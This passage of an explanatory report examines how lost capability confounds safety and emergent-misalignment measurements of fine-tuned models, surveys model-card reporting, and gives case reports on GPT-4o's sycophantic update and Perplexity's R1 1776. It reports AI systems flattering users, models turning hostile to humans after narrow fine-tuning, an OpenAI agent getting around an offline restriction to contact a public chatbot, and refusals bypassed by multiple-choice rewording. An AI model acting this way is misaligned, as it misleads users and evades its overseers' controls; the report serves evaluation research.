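These losses can appear in safety tests as well as tests of ability, and there a tester may mistake them for something else. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this at Canada's National Research Council, done for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets: general instructions, school mathematics (GSM8K), longer science problems with reasoning, multiple-choice school science (ARC) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ).

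They trained each combination of model and dataset with four LoRA settings for five passes through the data, and tested the model after every pass. The safety test used 1,840 harmful requests from existing collections. The researchers used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to judge the replies. They also measured accuracy on the training task and the perplexity of the replies, which is how badly another language model, in this case the older GPT-2, predicts the text. They used perplexity to measure coherence, because high perplexity often indicates text that makes little sense.

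After training on ARC, the most accurate version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 86.9 percent of the science questions correctly, up from 78.2 percent, but Llama Guard flagged 48.7 percent of its safety-test replies, up from 27.0 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the flagged share rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent. These numbers alone do not establish that the science content made the models dangerous.

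When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies, they found a different problem. The correct answer to every ARC question is a single letter, and the models had learned to answer other questions the same way. A model asked for help with a crime might reply "B". In one version of the smaller Qwen model, most replies to the safety questions were single characters, and Llama Guard classified many of them as unsafe. The researchers suspect that these replies are too different from those Llama Guard was trained to classify. Perhaps it classifies the question instead, which is about something dangerous.

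Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that "safe" would be the better verdict on a single-letter answer, because one letter gives a criminal no help. They are right about the harm, but a judge that followed this rule would give a perfect safety score to a model that answers "B" to everything.

### How one loss can push a score either way

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the judge. Let c be the share of replies that are coherent, h the share of those that are harmful, and u the share of incoherent replies that the judge marks as unsafe. The reported harm rate is then

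H = c × h + (1 − c) × u

Suppose the reference model always replies coherently and 10 percent of its replies are harmful, so H is 10 percent. After a modification, only 40 percent of replies are coherent, and 10 percent of those are still harmful. If the judge marks 60 percent of the incoherent replies as unsafe, H rises to 40 percent. If it marks none of them as unsafe, H falls to 4 percent. In this hypothetical example, the model looks either four times as dangerous as before or less than half as dangerous, depending on how the judge treats incoherent replies, even though the harmful share of coherent replies hasn't changed.

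The real results moved in both directions too. Training on BoolQ also produced very short, largely incoherent replies to the safety questions, yet the flagged share for the most accurate version of the smaller Qwen model fell to 5.2 percent, from 27.0 percent for the original. The share also fell to 8.5 percent after training on GSM8K, which calls for full written solutions, so the drop shouldn't be credited entirely to one-word answers. The harm rate alone can't show how much of the improvement was real.

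Reporting c and h separately avoids most of the confusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the training task, so that a model trained on multiple choice has to choose between harmful and harmless options. This seems especially worthwhile for a model that looks safe because it outputs so little, since even a single letter can do harm if it picks out the right option. They cite other research in which harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions got past models' refusals.

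A modified model can stay coherent and still lose capability. One that has lost its knowledge of pharmacology might still write fluent paragraphs about it, with normal perplexity. If someone asks it how to poison a neighbour, its useless reply could count as safe because the instructions would not work, or as unsafe because the model complied. Testers should decide whether they are measuring compliance or the ability to give instructions that work.

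A developer who confuses safety with incapacity may also choose the wrong remedy. SafeLoRA, a technique for repairing safety after fine-tuning, compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training and uses the difference to adjust later changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on all four models. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training on GSM8K.

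| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Replies flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A developer who looked only at the last column would pick the safest version and lose more than four-fifths of the improvement in mathematics. The most accurate SafeLoRA version keeps nearly all of that improvement and produces fewer than half as many flagged replies as ordinary LoRA. The researchers warn that format differences could have lowered some accuracy scores, so some of the apparent improvement may come from a more consistent answer format.

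Results for the other models varied. On GSM8K, SafeLoRA made the smaller Qwen model safer and more accurate than ordinary LoRA did. On the science problems, the larger Qwen model became less accurate and had more flagged replies. SafeLoRA also restored some of the coherence that models lost after training on ARC and BoolQ, so a falling harm rate on those tasks may partly reflect more coherent replies.

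Even with coherent replies, the choice of test affected the conclusion. After GSM8K training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. For the smallest Llama model trained on general instructions, the share of replies flagged as harmful often fell while the share that complied with the request rose. This can happen when a model responds to a dangerous question with safe general information, but the researchers suspect that small models' less coherent replies also confused the judges. If a developer reports results from only one collection and one judge, readers have little reason to believe that safety improved.

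### Checking emergent misalignment for lost ability

The same difficulty arises in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code, and it then suggested violence as a way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures such effects while also tracking lost ability.

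One study fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, including wrong legal advice, wrong mathematics and insecure code. The test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from made-up facts to help with weapons of mass destruction. For each model, the study removed items on the subject of that model's training data, because a model trained to give bad legal advice has not generalised if it only gives more bad legal advice. Two judge models scored the replies for coherence and behaviour.

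If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the benchmark reports

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the behaviour always occurs. This makes it easier to compare behaviours that start at different levels, but it can make a modest rise look large. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers about 70 percent of the time, so an average rise of 12 points became a Δ of 0.425.

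Domingues and colleagues also tested each model's ability in school science, school mathematics and instruction following. They flag a result as possibly confounded if average capability falls by more than 5 percentage points while misbehaviour rises. Two of the eight models met this criterion when averaged over the thirteen datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the highest overall Δ, at 0.565, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and had a Δ of 0.217. The larger Gemma-3-12B had almost the same Δ (0.220), but its capability scores rose slightly, so at least in that pair, similar amounts of misbehaviour appeared with and without a loss of capability.

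Averaging over datasets hides some losses. Training on wrong legal advice lowered models' scores by an average of 10.6 points in science and 5.6 in mathematics, but only 0.3 in instruction following. The mean of these losses, 5.5 points, exceeds the threshold, though most of the models pass on their overall averages. Training on wrong mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 22.6 points. Domingues and colleagues exclude that figure from the capability average because it concerns the training subject. It is also hard to interpret, since a model that has learned to give wrong answers will fail a mathematics test even if it could still work out the right ones.

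For four of the behaviours, lost ability could easily pass for bad intent. The benchmark compares the reply with a correct answer when it scores hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and discrimination. A model that has forgotten a fact will get it wrong, and the judge may count this as misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues therefore checked whether the models that lost more ability also misbehaved more. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the change in capability and the change in behaviour was

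- -0.27 for hallucination
- -0.16 for deception
- -0.07 for sycophancy
- -0.04 for discrimination

All four correlations are negative, as one would expect if lost ability contributed, but they are weak evidence that it did. Even for hallucination, capability change would account for only about 7 percent of the variation (-0.27 squared is about 0.07).

Weak correlations do not rule out the problem. About 70 percent of the hallucination questions concern history or culture, while the capability tests cover science, mathematics and instructions, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of history without failing any of them. Capability scores based on a limited number of questions are also noisy, which tends to weaken correlations. A test of factual recall on the same subjects as the hallucination questions would have been more convincing.

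The matched controls are stronger evidence. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The average Δ over the four behaviours was 0.261 with the bad answers and -0.023 with the good ones. Capability changed by -1.4 points with the bad answers and +0.1 points with the good ones. If the misbehaviour came from fine-tuning in general damaging the models' knowledge, the controls should have shown much of it too, and they did not. Training on bad answers may still damage particular knowledge that training on good answers doesn't, but the gap in measured capability is small, so this is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

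Insecure code was the exception, because its control used different prompts. After training on secure code, the Ministral-3-14B control reached a Δ of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Ministral-3-14B was also the model that lost the most capability.

Coherence could change greatly while capability scores barely moved. Qwen3-8B gained 1 point on the three capability tests, but the share of its replies that were coherent fell by 26.5 points. Domingues and colleagues would have concluded that the model was intact if they had relied on those tests alone. They excluded incoherent replies from the behaviour scores, which prevents the error that Llama Guard made with single letters but leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of replies. The results hardly changed when they used only items that both the original and modified models had answered coherently.

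### Small models and short training runs

These experiments are most informative for someone in the medical company's position, with an open model from another developer and a modest set of examples. They are less informative about the updates that frontier developers make to their own models. The largest model in any of them has 80 billion weights, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues used none larger than 8 billion. Thede and colleagues note that the full training pipelines of current models can involve as much data as early pretraining did, which is far more than they used. A frontier developer can also mix some of its model's original training data back in, which might preserve more than the general material available to Thede and colleagues.

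It isn't clear whether a larger experiment would find more damage or less. Thede and colleagues found no steady trend with size between 4 and 80 billion weights, so there is little reason to assume that still larger models would avoid these losses. Longer training could do more damage or undo some of it. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, for reasons they could not explain. A tester who stopped after one pass would have underestimated the safety of many of the final models.

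A finding of no effect may also reflect a weak modification. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest Qwen model that Domingues and colleagues tested, had an overall Δ of 0.001. The model might be unusually resistant, or the training might have changed too little of it. Its design differs from that of most language models, and the LoRA training changed the attention weights, which combine information from different parts of a text, in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers think this may explain the result. Another form of training might change the model more, so the figure does not guarantee that the model is resistant. Each combination in the study also had only one training run, so the reported intervals do not include variation between runs.

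Evidence about fine-tuning does not automatically apply to other modifications, and none of these experiments includes unlearning, knowledge editing or quantisation. Thede and colleagues say that their suite would work equally well for compression and knowledge editing. A developer who unlearns hazardous chemistry could also use it to check for damage to ordinary chemistry and many other areas. For quantisation, the paired comparisons by Singh and by Kübler and colleagues are better evidence.

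### Results that need no broad capability test

A behavioural finding doesn't need a full capability suite if it claims only that a behaviour can occur. If researchers report that training on insecure code can lead a model to argue for eradicating humanity, they need to show that the replies are coherent, that the original model didn't give them, and preferably that a control model doesn't either. Whether the model also became worse at algebra hardly matters, because that wouldn't usually explain coherent replies of this kind.

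What else a test needs depends partly on how it defines bad behaviour. In EMERGE, the other four behaviours are dangerous content, abuse, help with weapons and hostility to humans, and a model passes by refusing or giving a safe reply. A model that has lost ability would usually be worse at writing a usable attack plan, so a rise in coherent, harmful replies is hard to explain by lost ability. The unmodified Ministral-3-14B almost never expressed hostility to humans. After training, the rate rose by an average of 46 points among coherent replies. This is still evidence that the training can induce hostility, even though the model lost enough capability to trigger the flag. Lost ability could explain a rise in harmful replies if the model could no longer recognise dangerous requests, but a developer would still need to fix that model.

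Claims about the size of an effect need more support. Ministral-3-14B had nearly twice the overall Δ of Llama-3.3-70B, but it also lost about 5 points more capability, so Domingues and colleagues are right not to attribute all of its score to a change in disposition. Ranking two training methods by how much sycophancy they cause also requires checking whether one of them left the model less able to recognise the correct answer.

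Controls are most needed when a developer claims that a modification made its model safer, because a model that has only lost an ability can get the same score. Suppose a medical model trained to be cautious tells every patient with a tight chest to seek urgent help. Coherent transcripts are enough to show that the training can produce this advice. To claim that patients are safer, the company also has to test the model on cases of pulled muscles and mild indigestion, to see whether it can still distinguish them from emergencies.

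## Surveys of reporting: what is left out, and why

A medical association deciding whether to recommend the cautious model usually has only what the company published. For a downloadable model, that is often a model card, a page that describes the model and sometimes gives test results. Several groups of researchers have read large numbers of model cards, release reports and papers and counted what they contain. These counts cover only what was reported, so they can't distinguish a test that a developer ran and kept private from one that nobody ran.

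### Even studies of forgetting test few abilities

Researchers who study forgetting look for lost abilities, so one would expect them to test broadly. Thede and colleagues checked 13 earlier studies of forgetting against the 14 kinds of ability and behaviour that CapTrack covers. The table shows how many of the studies measured each kind.

| What the studies measured | Studies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
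| Factual knowledge | 9 |
| Using information given in the prompt | 5 |
| Robustness, for example to rewording or other languages | 5 |
| Reasoning | 3 |
| Willingness to answer | 2 |
| Following instructions | 2 |
| Keeping to an output format | 1 |
| Faithfulness to facts and sources | 0 |
| Tool use | 0 |
| Consistency over several turns | 0 |
| Coverage of relevant information, style, long documents, citations | 0 for each |

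No study covered more than four of the 14 kinds, and the average was about two. A hospital that wants the medical model to look up doses with a software tool would learn nothing about tool use from these studies. In CapTrack's own experiments, tool use suffered when a task needed several calls. Thede and colleagues chose the categories to describe their own suite, so it covers all of them. Other categories would change some of the counts, but the studies would probably still concentrate on factual knowledge.

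### Model cards for popular models and for their derivatives

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models, as of 11 January 2026, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. It found that 99.6 percent had a model card and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields.

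The second figure offers limited reassurance because many safety sections give only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing a test or the failures it found. Popularity is not a guide to quality either, since download numbers explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Qwen.

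Model cards report capability scores more often than safety evaluations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90 percent. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. But a score on a modified model's card doesn't show how much capability the modification preserved unless the card also gives the reference model's score.

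Documentation seems much thinner among modified models that individuals and small groups upload. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected 1,253 fine-tuned versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in January 2026. A search for terms about fine-tuning and safety left 521 with a usable description. They had another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer four yes-or-no questions about each description. According to its answers, 436 explained the training method, 422 the task, 148 the training data, and 60 any safety-related intent or measures. Those 60 are 12 percent of the descriptions and 5 percent of all the models. Among all versions collected of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 10 percent explained any safety-related intent or measures.

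These figures are rough, because a small language model can misread a description. A "safety measure" may also weaken safeguards. For example, Han and Takahashi list a safety note for a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals. They also asked about safety intent, not capability tests, so the count doesn't show how many makers checked for lost abilities. Still, fewer than a third of the descriptions named the training data, which takes considerably less work than a paired comparison with the reference model.

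The difference between 75 percent and 5 percent does not measure the documentation gap between popular models and their derivatives, because the two studies used different tests. Chae and colleagues searched for safety terms, while Han and Takahashi applied the stricter test of whether a description explicitly documented safety intent or measures. A gap is still plausible, since large companies supply many of the most-downloaded models and have staff to write the model cards.

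### Release reports: capability scores and little on social impact

Developers of general-purpose models usually publish capability scores at release and much less about social impact. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 release reports and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A report got 0 for a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

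Reuel and colleagues' choice of sources probably exaggerates this gap. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias was included because it tested bias, but they scored every release report on all seven subjects and counted each missing subject as zero. On the other hand, the 0.77 seems to include reports that developers published after release, which tend to be more detailed. Release-time averages were 0.77 for academic developers, 0.56 for companies and for non-profits, and 0.36 for government bodies. A typical company's release report therefore falls between saying nothing about a subject and mentioning it vaguely.

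The survey has three limits that matter for modified models:

- Reuel and colleagues left out models fine-tuned for particular uses, so the medical model would not have qualified.
- They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which concern dangerous capabilities like help with biological weapons. A developer could test those thoroughly and still score near zero.
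- They recorded whether a report described a test, and in how much detail, without judging whether the test was sound. A detailed account of a bad test could score 3.

### Behavioural research often has the opposite gap

Researchers who change a model's behaviour tend to measure that behaviour closely and report little about the model's general ability. Nobody seems to have counted how often they omit capability tests across the whole field. Vishnubhotla and colleagues call performance on the training task "often neglected" in research on fine-tuning and safety, but this is a judgement rather than a count.

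The nearest thing to a count of what reports leave out concerns steering. This method changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a chosen direction to its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) lists what 12 earlier works on steering checked besides the intended change. Three tested performance on standard benchmarks, five tested only whether the text stayed coherent, and four tested neither. A model can still write coherently after losing knowledge of a subject such as pharmacology, so nine of the 12 give little evidence about lost ability.

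Goyal and Daumé compiled the list as background to their own experiments, and it isn't a random sample. Even if it were, three out of 12 would be compatible with a true share of about 5 to 57 percent. The list supports the claim that such omissions are common in steering research, but it can't show how common they are in research on fine-tuning or unlearning.

Some behavioural studies do test ability thoroughly. EMERGE includes three capability tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which compares ways of limiting emergent misalignment, ran eight benchmarks on every model to see whether lost ability could explain the differences in misalignment. Most scores stayed in a narrow band. The paper reports each benchmark separately as well as the average, and concludes only that a catastrophic loss of ability was not an obvious explanation.

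### Why capability tests go missing

Most of the direct testimony about motives comes from Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and further introductions, so they may not be typical. The interviewees were explaining why social-impact tests were missing, and their reasons may not apply to missing capability tests.

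One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. This would explain why release reports favour capability scores, which help sell a model. Researchers who publish a method for reducing sycophancy have a different incentive, because their main result is the drop in sycophancy.

A narrow research question is probably the most innocent reason for omitting a capability test, though this is an inference from how studies are designed. AxBench, one of the works on Goyal and Daumé's list, tests whether a steered model can bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its replies even where it makes no sense. Someone studying whether this is possible has little need for a mathematics test. The omission becomes a problem when a developer reads the paper as evidence that the method is ready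 for use.

In explaining why social-impact tests are omitted, one interviewee mentioned a lack of research staff, and another said that designing new evaluation frameworks takes a great deal of time. Limited resources may also explain why capability tests are omitted, but this is an inference, and capability testers can at least use existing benchmarks and scoring software. Mamirov and colleagues attribute poor documentation to cost, commercial secrecy, teams that work separately and competing reporting standards, but they argue for these causes without measuring them.

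Some developers may believe that a small update is harmless, though this too is inferred. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning on harmless data has made their model less safe. These developers may not expect a loss of ability either, and a policy that exempts minor updates from retesting would rest on the same assumption. *SafeTune* (2026), which introduces software for checking fine-tuned models, found that changes in safety depended on both the model and the subject of the training, and recommends measuring each checkpoint that will be deployed.

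The counts from CapTrack show that researchers rely on a few familiar benchmarks. Why they do so is less clear, though using the same tests as earlier papers makes results easier to compare. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that in steering experiments on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, preserving scores on MMLU and two other common benchmarks did not guarantee that a model kept its mathematical ability or its basic ability to predict text. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, warns that unlearning benchmarks often define a model's remaining usefulness in their own way, which may not match the tests a developer would run before release.

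Developers may also run tests and not publish them, though the evidence for this is partial. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 13 percent of first-party entries came from reports published after release, and fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half late. The data don't show whether the developers already had these results at release. *SoK* states that every language model undergoes internal performance testing before release or deployment. That is probably true of large companies, but it seems doubtful that all 1,253 versions of Llama-3.2-1B were tested.

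Finally, developers may leave out results because they are unwelcome. Interviewees described this for social impact. One said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything", and another said that their company downplays bias because of the political climate. Reporting on both subjects has declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey. Some developers have probably left out capability losses for the same reason, but these interviews don't document a case.

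### What a capability test would cost

Published prices for running a whole capability suite are scarce, so the cost has to be estimated. The main expense in computing is usually generating the replies. The number of hours needed is

hours = M × N × R × T / (3,600 × S)

where M is the number of models, N the number of test items, R the number of runs, T the average length of a reply in tokens (words or pieces of words), and S the number of tokens the equipment produces per second.

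Suppose the medical company runs CapTrack's roughly 19,300 items three times each on its reference model and its modified model, which both have 8 billion weights. If replies average 500 tokens and one rented processor produces 2,500 tokens per second and costs $3 an hour, the two models generate 57.9 million tokens in 6.4 hours, for about $19.

The reply length, speed and price are assumptions, and the total leaves out the time for processing long prompts and the fees for a judge model. A model that reasons for 5,000 tokens before each answer would raise the cost to about $190. Larger models would need more or better processors. But if an employee costing $500 a day spends two days setting up the tests and reading replies, that $1,000 is more than either computing estimate.

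A smaller test, with five benchmarks of 2,800 items each run once on both models, would cost about $5 under the first set of assumptions. For a company releasing one small model, computing cost is therefore a poor excuse for having no capability results, though the staff time needed is a better one.

Research projects can cost much more to test because they produce so many models. For example, running all of CapTrack three times on each of the 400 checkpoints from Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments would take about 1,290 hours and cost $3,900 at the same assumed speed and price. Testing only the most accurate checkpoint for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset would reduce the cost to about $190.

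### What a missing test implies

A missing capability result doesn't mean that the model lost capability. Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods and found that they largely preserved general knowledge, mathematics and fluency. The earlier papers that skipped these tests may well have described methods that would have passed them.

How much a missing test result should worry a reader depends on why it is missing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 modified models have lost an important ability, and that developers who test their models publish 90 percent of the good results and half of the bad ones. If every developer tests, 180 models will have no published result, and 100 of them, or 56 percent, will be damaged. If only half of the developers test, 590 models will have no published result, and 150 of them, or 25 percent, will be damaged, which is only slightly more than the 20 percent among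 all models.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the medical association should worry more when a large company reports no test results than when a student reports none, because the company almost certainly ran the tests and the student probably didn't. In both cases, the association can't rule out a capability confound and shouldn't repeat a claim that the modification had no side effects.

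Reporting good capability results doesn't show that a model is safe. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines steering intended to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed, but safety scores did. Steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests on one safety test by 39 to 85 points, an apparent improvement, while steering against sycophancy moved safety scores slightly up or down depending on the model and the test. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, models steered to refuse fewer harmless requests kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly harmful ones, but they became easier to trick with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

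### A minimal report

Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields for every high-impact model, including the exact names of its benchmarks. Chae and colleagues want a safety card that also lists the earlier models that influenced the new one. A report on a modified model also has to compare it with its reference model.

This comparison can be short. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 13 capability measures in one table and gives the difference and its standard error for most of them. But the table compares two versions that have both undergone unlearning, one with an existing method and one with the new technique added. It shows how much capability changed when the technique was added, but a user would also want to know how much unlearning changed capability compared with the original model. The paper calls capability "preserved" because the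 differences are small relative to their errors. But the HumanEval score fell by 3.7 points on 164 problems, and those figures can only rule out a drop of more than about 13 points.

The table below shows what the medical company could report. All the entries are invented except the reasoning result, which comes from the earlier worked example.

| What to report | Entry for the cautious medical model |
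|---|---|
| Models compared | Exact versions of the reference model and the released checkpoint, with the training method, data and quantisation |
| Intended change | Recommends urgent care in 92% of 500 new emergency cases (reference model: 71%) and 9% of 500 minor cases (reference model: 6%) |
| Capabilities | Reasoning, 1,000 items: 55 correct answers lost, 45 gained; change of -1 point, 95% interval -3 to +1; margin of 2 points set before training; preservation not shown |
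| Safety | Share of coherent replies, and share of those that are harmful, for both models on two sets of harmful requests |
| Scoring | Same prompts and settings for both models; 0.4% of replies unreadable (reference model: 0.3%) |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, tool use, long documents |
| Who tested | Company staff; no outside rerun; item-by-item results available to download |

The company would add a line for each further capability it tested. A research paper that claims only that a behaviour can occur can report less, but it should still state whether anyone tested general ability.

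The row for what the company did not test takes almost no effort to fill in. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients could see that the company had not tested the model's Spanish, and could run its own test before letting patients use it.

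## Case reports: model updates tested by their own developers

Some case reports follow a single model update from training to release, and sometimes to withdrawal, so they show why the developer decided to release it. Published test scores rarely show this. Much of the evidence comes from the developers, who know the most about what happened but also have the most reason to describe it favorably.

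### The case for internal testing

Internal testers have access that few outsiders get. Staff at the medical company can compare every checkpoint, search the training data and ask a colleague why the scoring program rewards long answers. They can also run an A/B test, which outsiders can't do without the company's permission. An A/B test gives the new model to some users and the old one to others and compares how the two groups respond.

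Testers who know how a model was trained can also find the cause of a fault more easily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), updates to ChatGPT often combine many small changes to training, which staff first test separately. If the combined model has a fault, they can retrain it without one of the changes and see whether the fault disappears. An outside tester could describe the fault but would have to guess at its cause.

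Internal monitoring can also detect problems quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline during training got around the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would probably never have known about the incident.

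Finally, a developer can act on what it finds. The medical company can retrain, delay or withdraw its model as soon as its staff discover a problem, while an outside evaluator usually has to persuade the company to act. Internal testing is probably the best method available for a fault that the developer is looking for and is willing to fix.

### GPT-4o: good scores and a sycophantic model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update changed how the model used memory, newer data and feedback from users. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

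OpenAI's normal release process included several kinds of test. The table shows what the company later reported about each.

| Test | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
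| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No specific result reported |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model flatters users or validates bad ideas | Missing from the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that work had not become part of the release process, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some of the testers were more worried about the model's tone and style.

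OpenAI had encouraging numbers, but a few experts felt a vague unease about the update. The company decided to launch it and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, encouraging their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

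In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, published on 2 May, the company said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together, by weakening the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training scores each reply as

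reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × feedback score

where w is the weight on user feedback. An honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.5. A flattering reply has scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on feedback (w) | Reward for the honest reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, neither change alone makes flattery advantageous, but the two together do. These numbers are hypothetical. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

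The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would do well on such a test whether or not its advice was good.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. He is right about this launch, but his criticism is hard to turn into a rule because OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, blocking every update that made testers uneasy would block many good ones.

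It would have been better to delay the launch long enough to measure the behavior that caused the unease. Testers could have given both versions a few hundred rash plans, such as stopping a prescribed drug without telling a doctor, and counted how often each version approved. They would also have needed some sensible plans for comparison.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned fuller release notes and an optional early-testing phase for users. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

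### R1 1776: three claims and three different outcomes

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 modified to answer questions that the original censored. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights. According to the news article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity fine-tuned the model on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about them.

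Perplexity claims on the model card for *R1 1776* that the model is uncensored and accurate, and that its reasoning is intact. Outsiders tested all three claims.

To test R1 1776 for censorship, Perplexity used more than 1,000 questions in several languages, with people and language models as judges. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the judges rated every answer from R1 1776 as uncensored, while the original model had censored its answers to about 85 percent of the sensitive questions.

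Researchers outside Perplexity reproduced this result in English. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that the original model censored, and R1 1776 showed none of the forms of censorship they had defined. They gathered the prompts themselves, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, so the result doesn't depend on Perplexity's choice of questions.

China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, tried the free version of R1 1776 and found its answers in Chinese "largely unaltered". The model still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and praised the government's human rights record in Xinjiang. These were spot checks without a count, so they don't show how often this happened, but they are hard to reconcile with Perplexity's perfect score on a multilingual test. Perplexity may have asked few such questions in Chinese, or its judges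 may have looked for evasion and accepted a fluent statement of the official position as an answer.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They searched automatically for subjects that the model refused to discuss, instead of using a fixed list of questions. The unquantised model resisted censorship, but the 8-bit version gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Quantising the model to save memory could therefore bring back some of the behaviour that Perplexity had tried to remove.

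The accuracy claim held up less well when Naseh and colleagues tested it. They compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their prompts with answers from the original model, which they had prompted in a way that usually got past its censorship. Two language models judged which answer was more accurate. One chose the original model's answer in 58 percent of cases and the other in 62.5 percent. In one example, a judge faulted R1 1776 for calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

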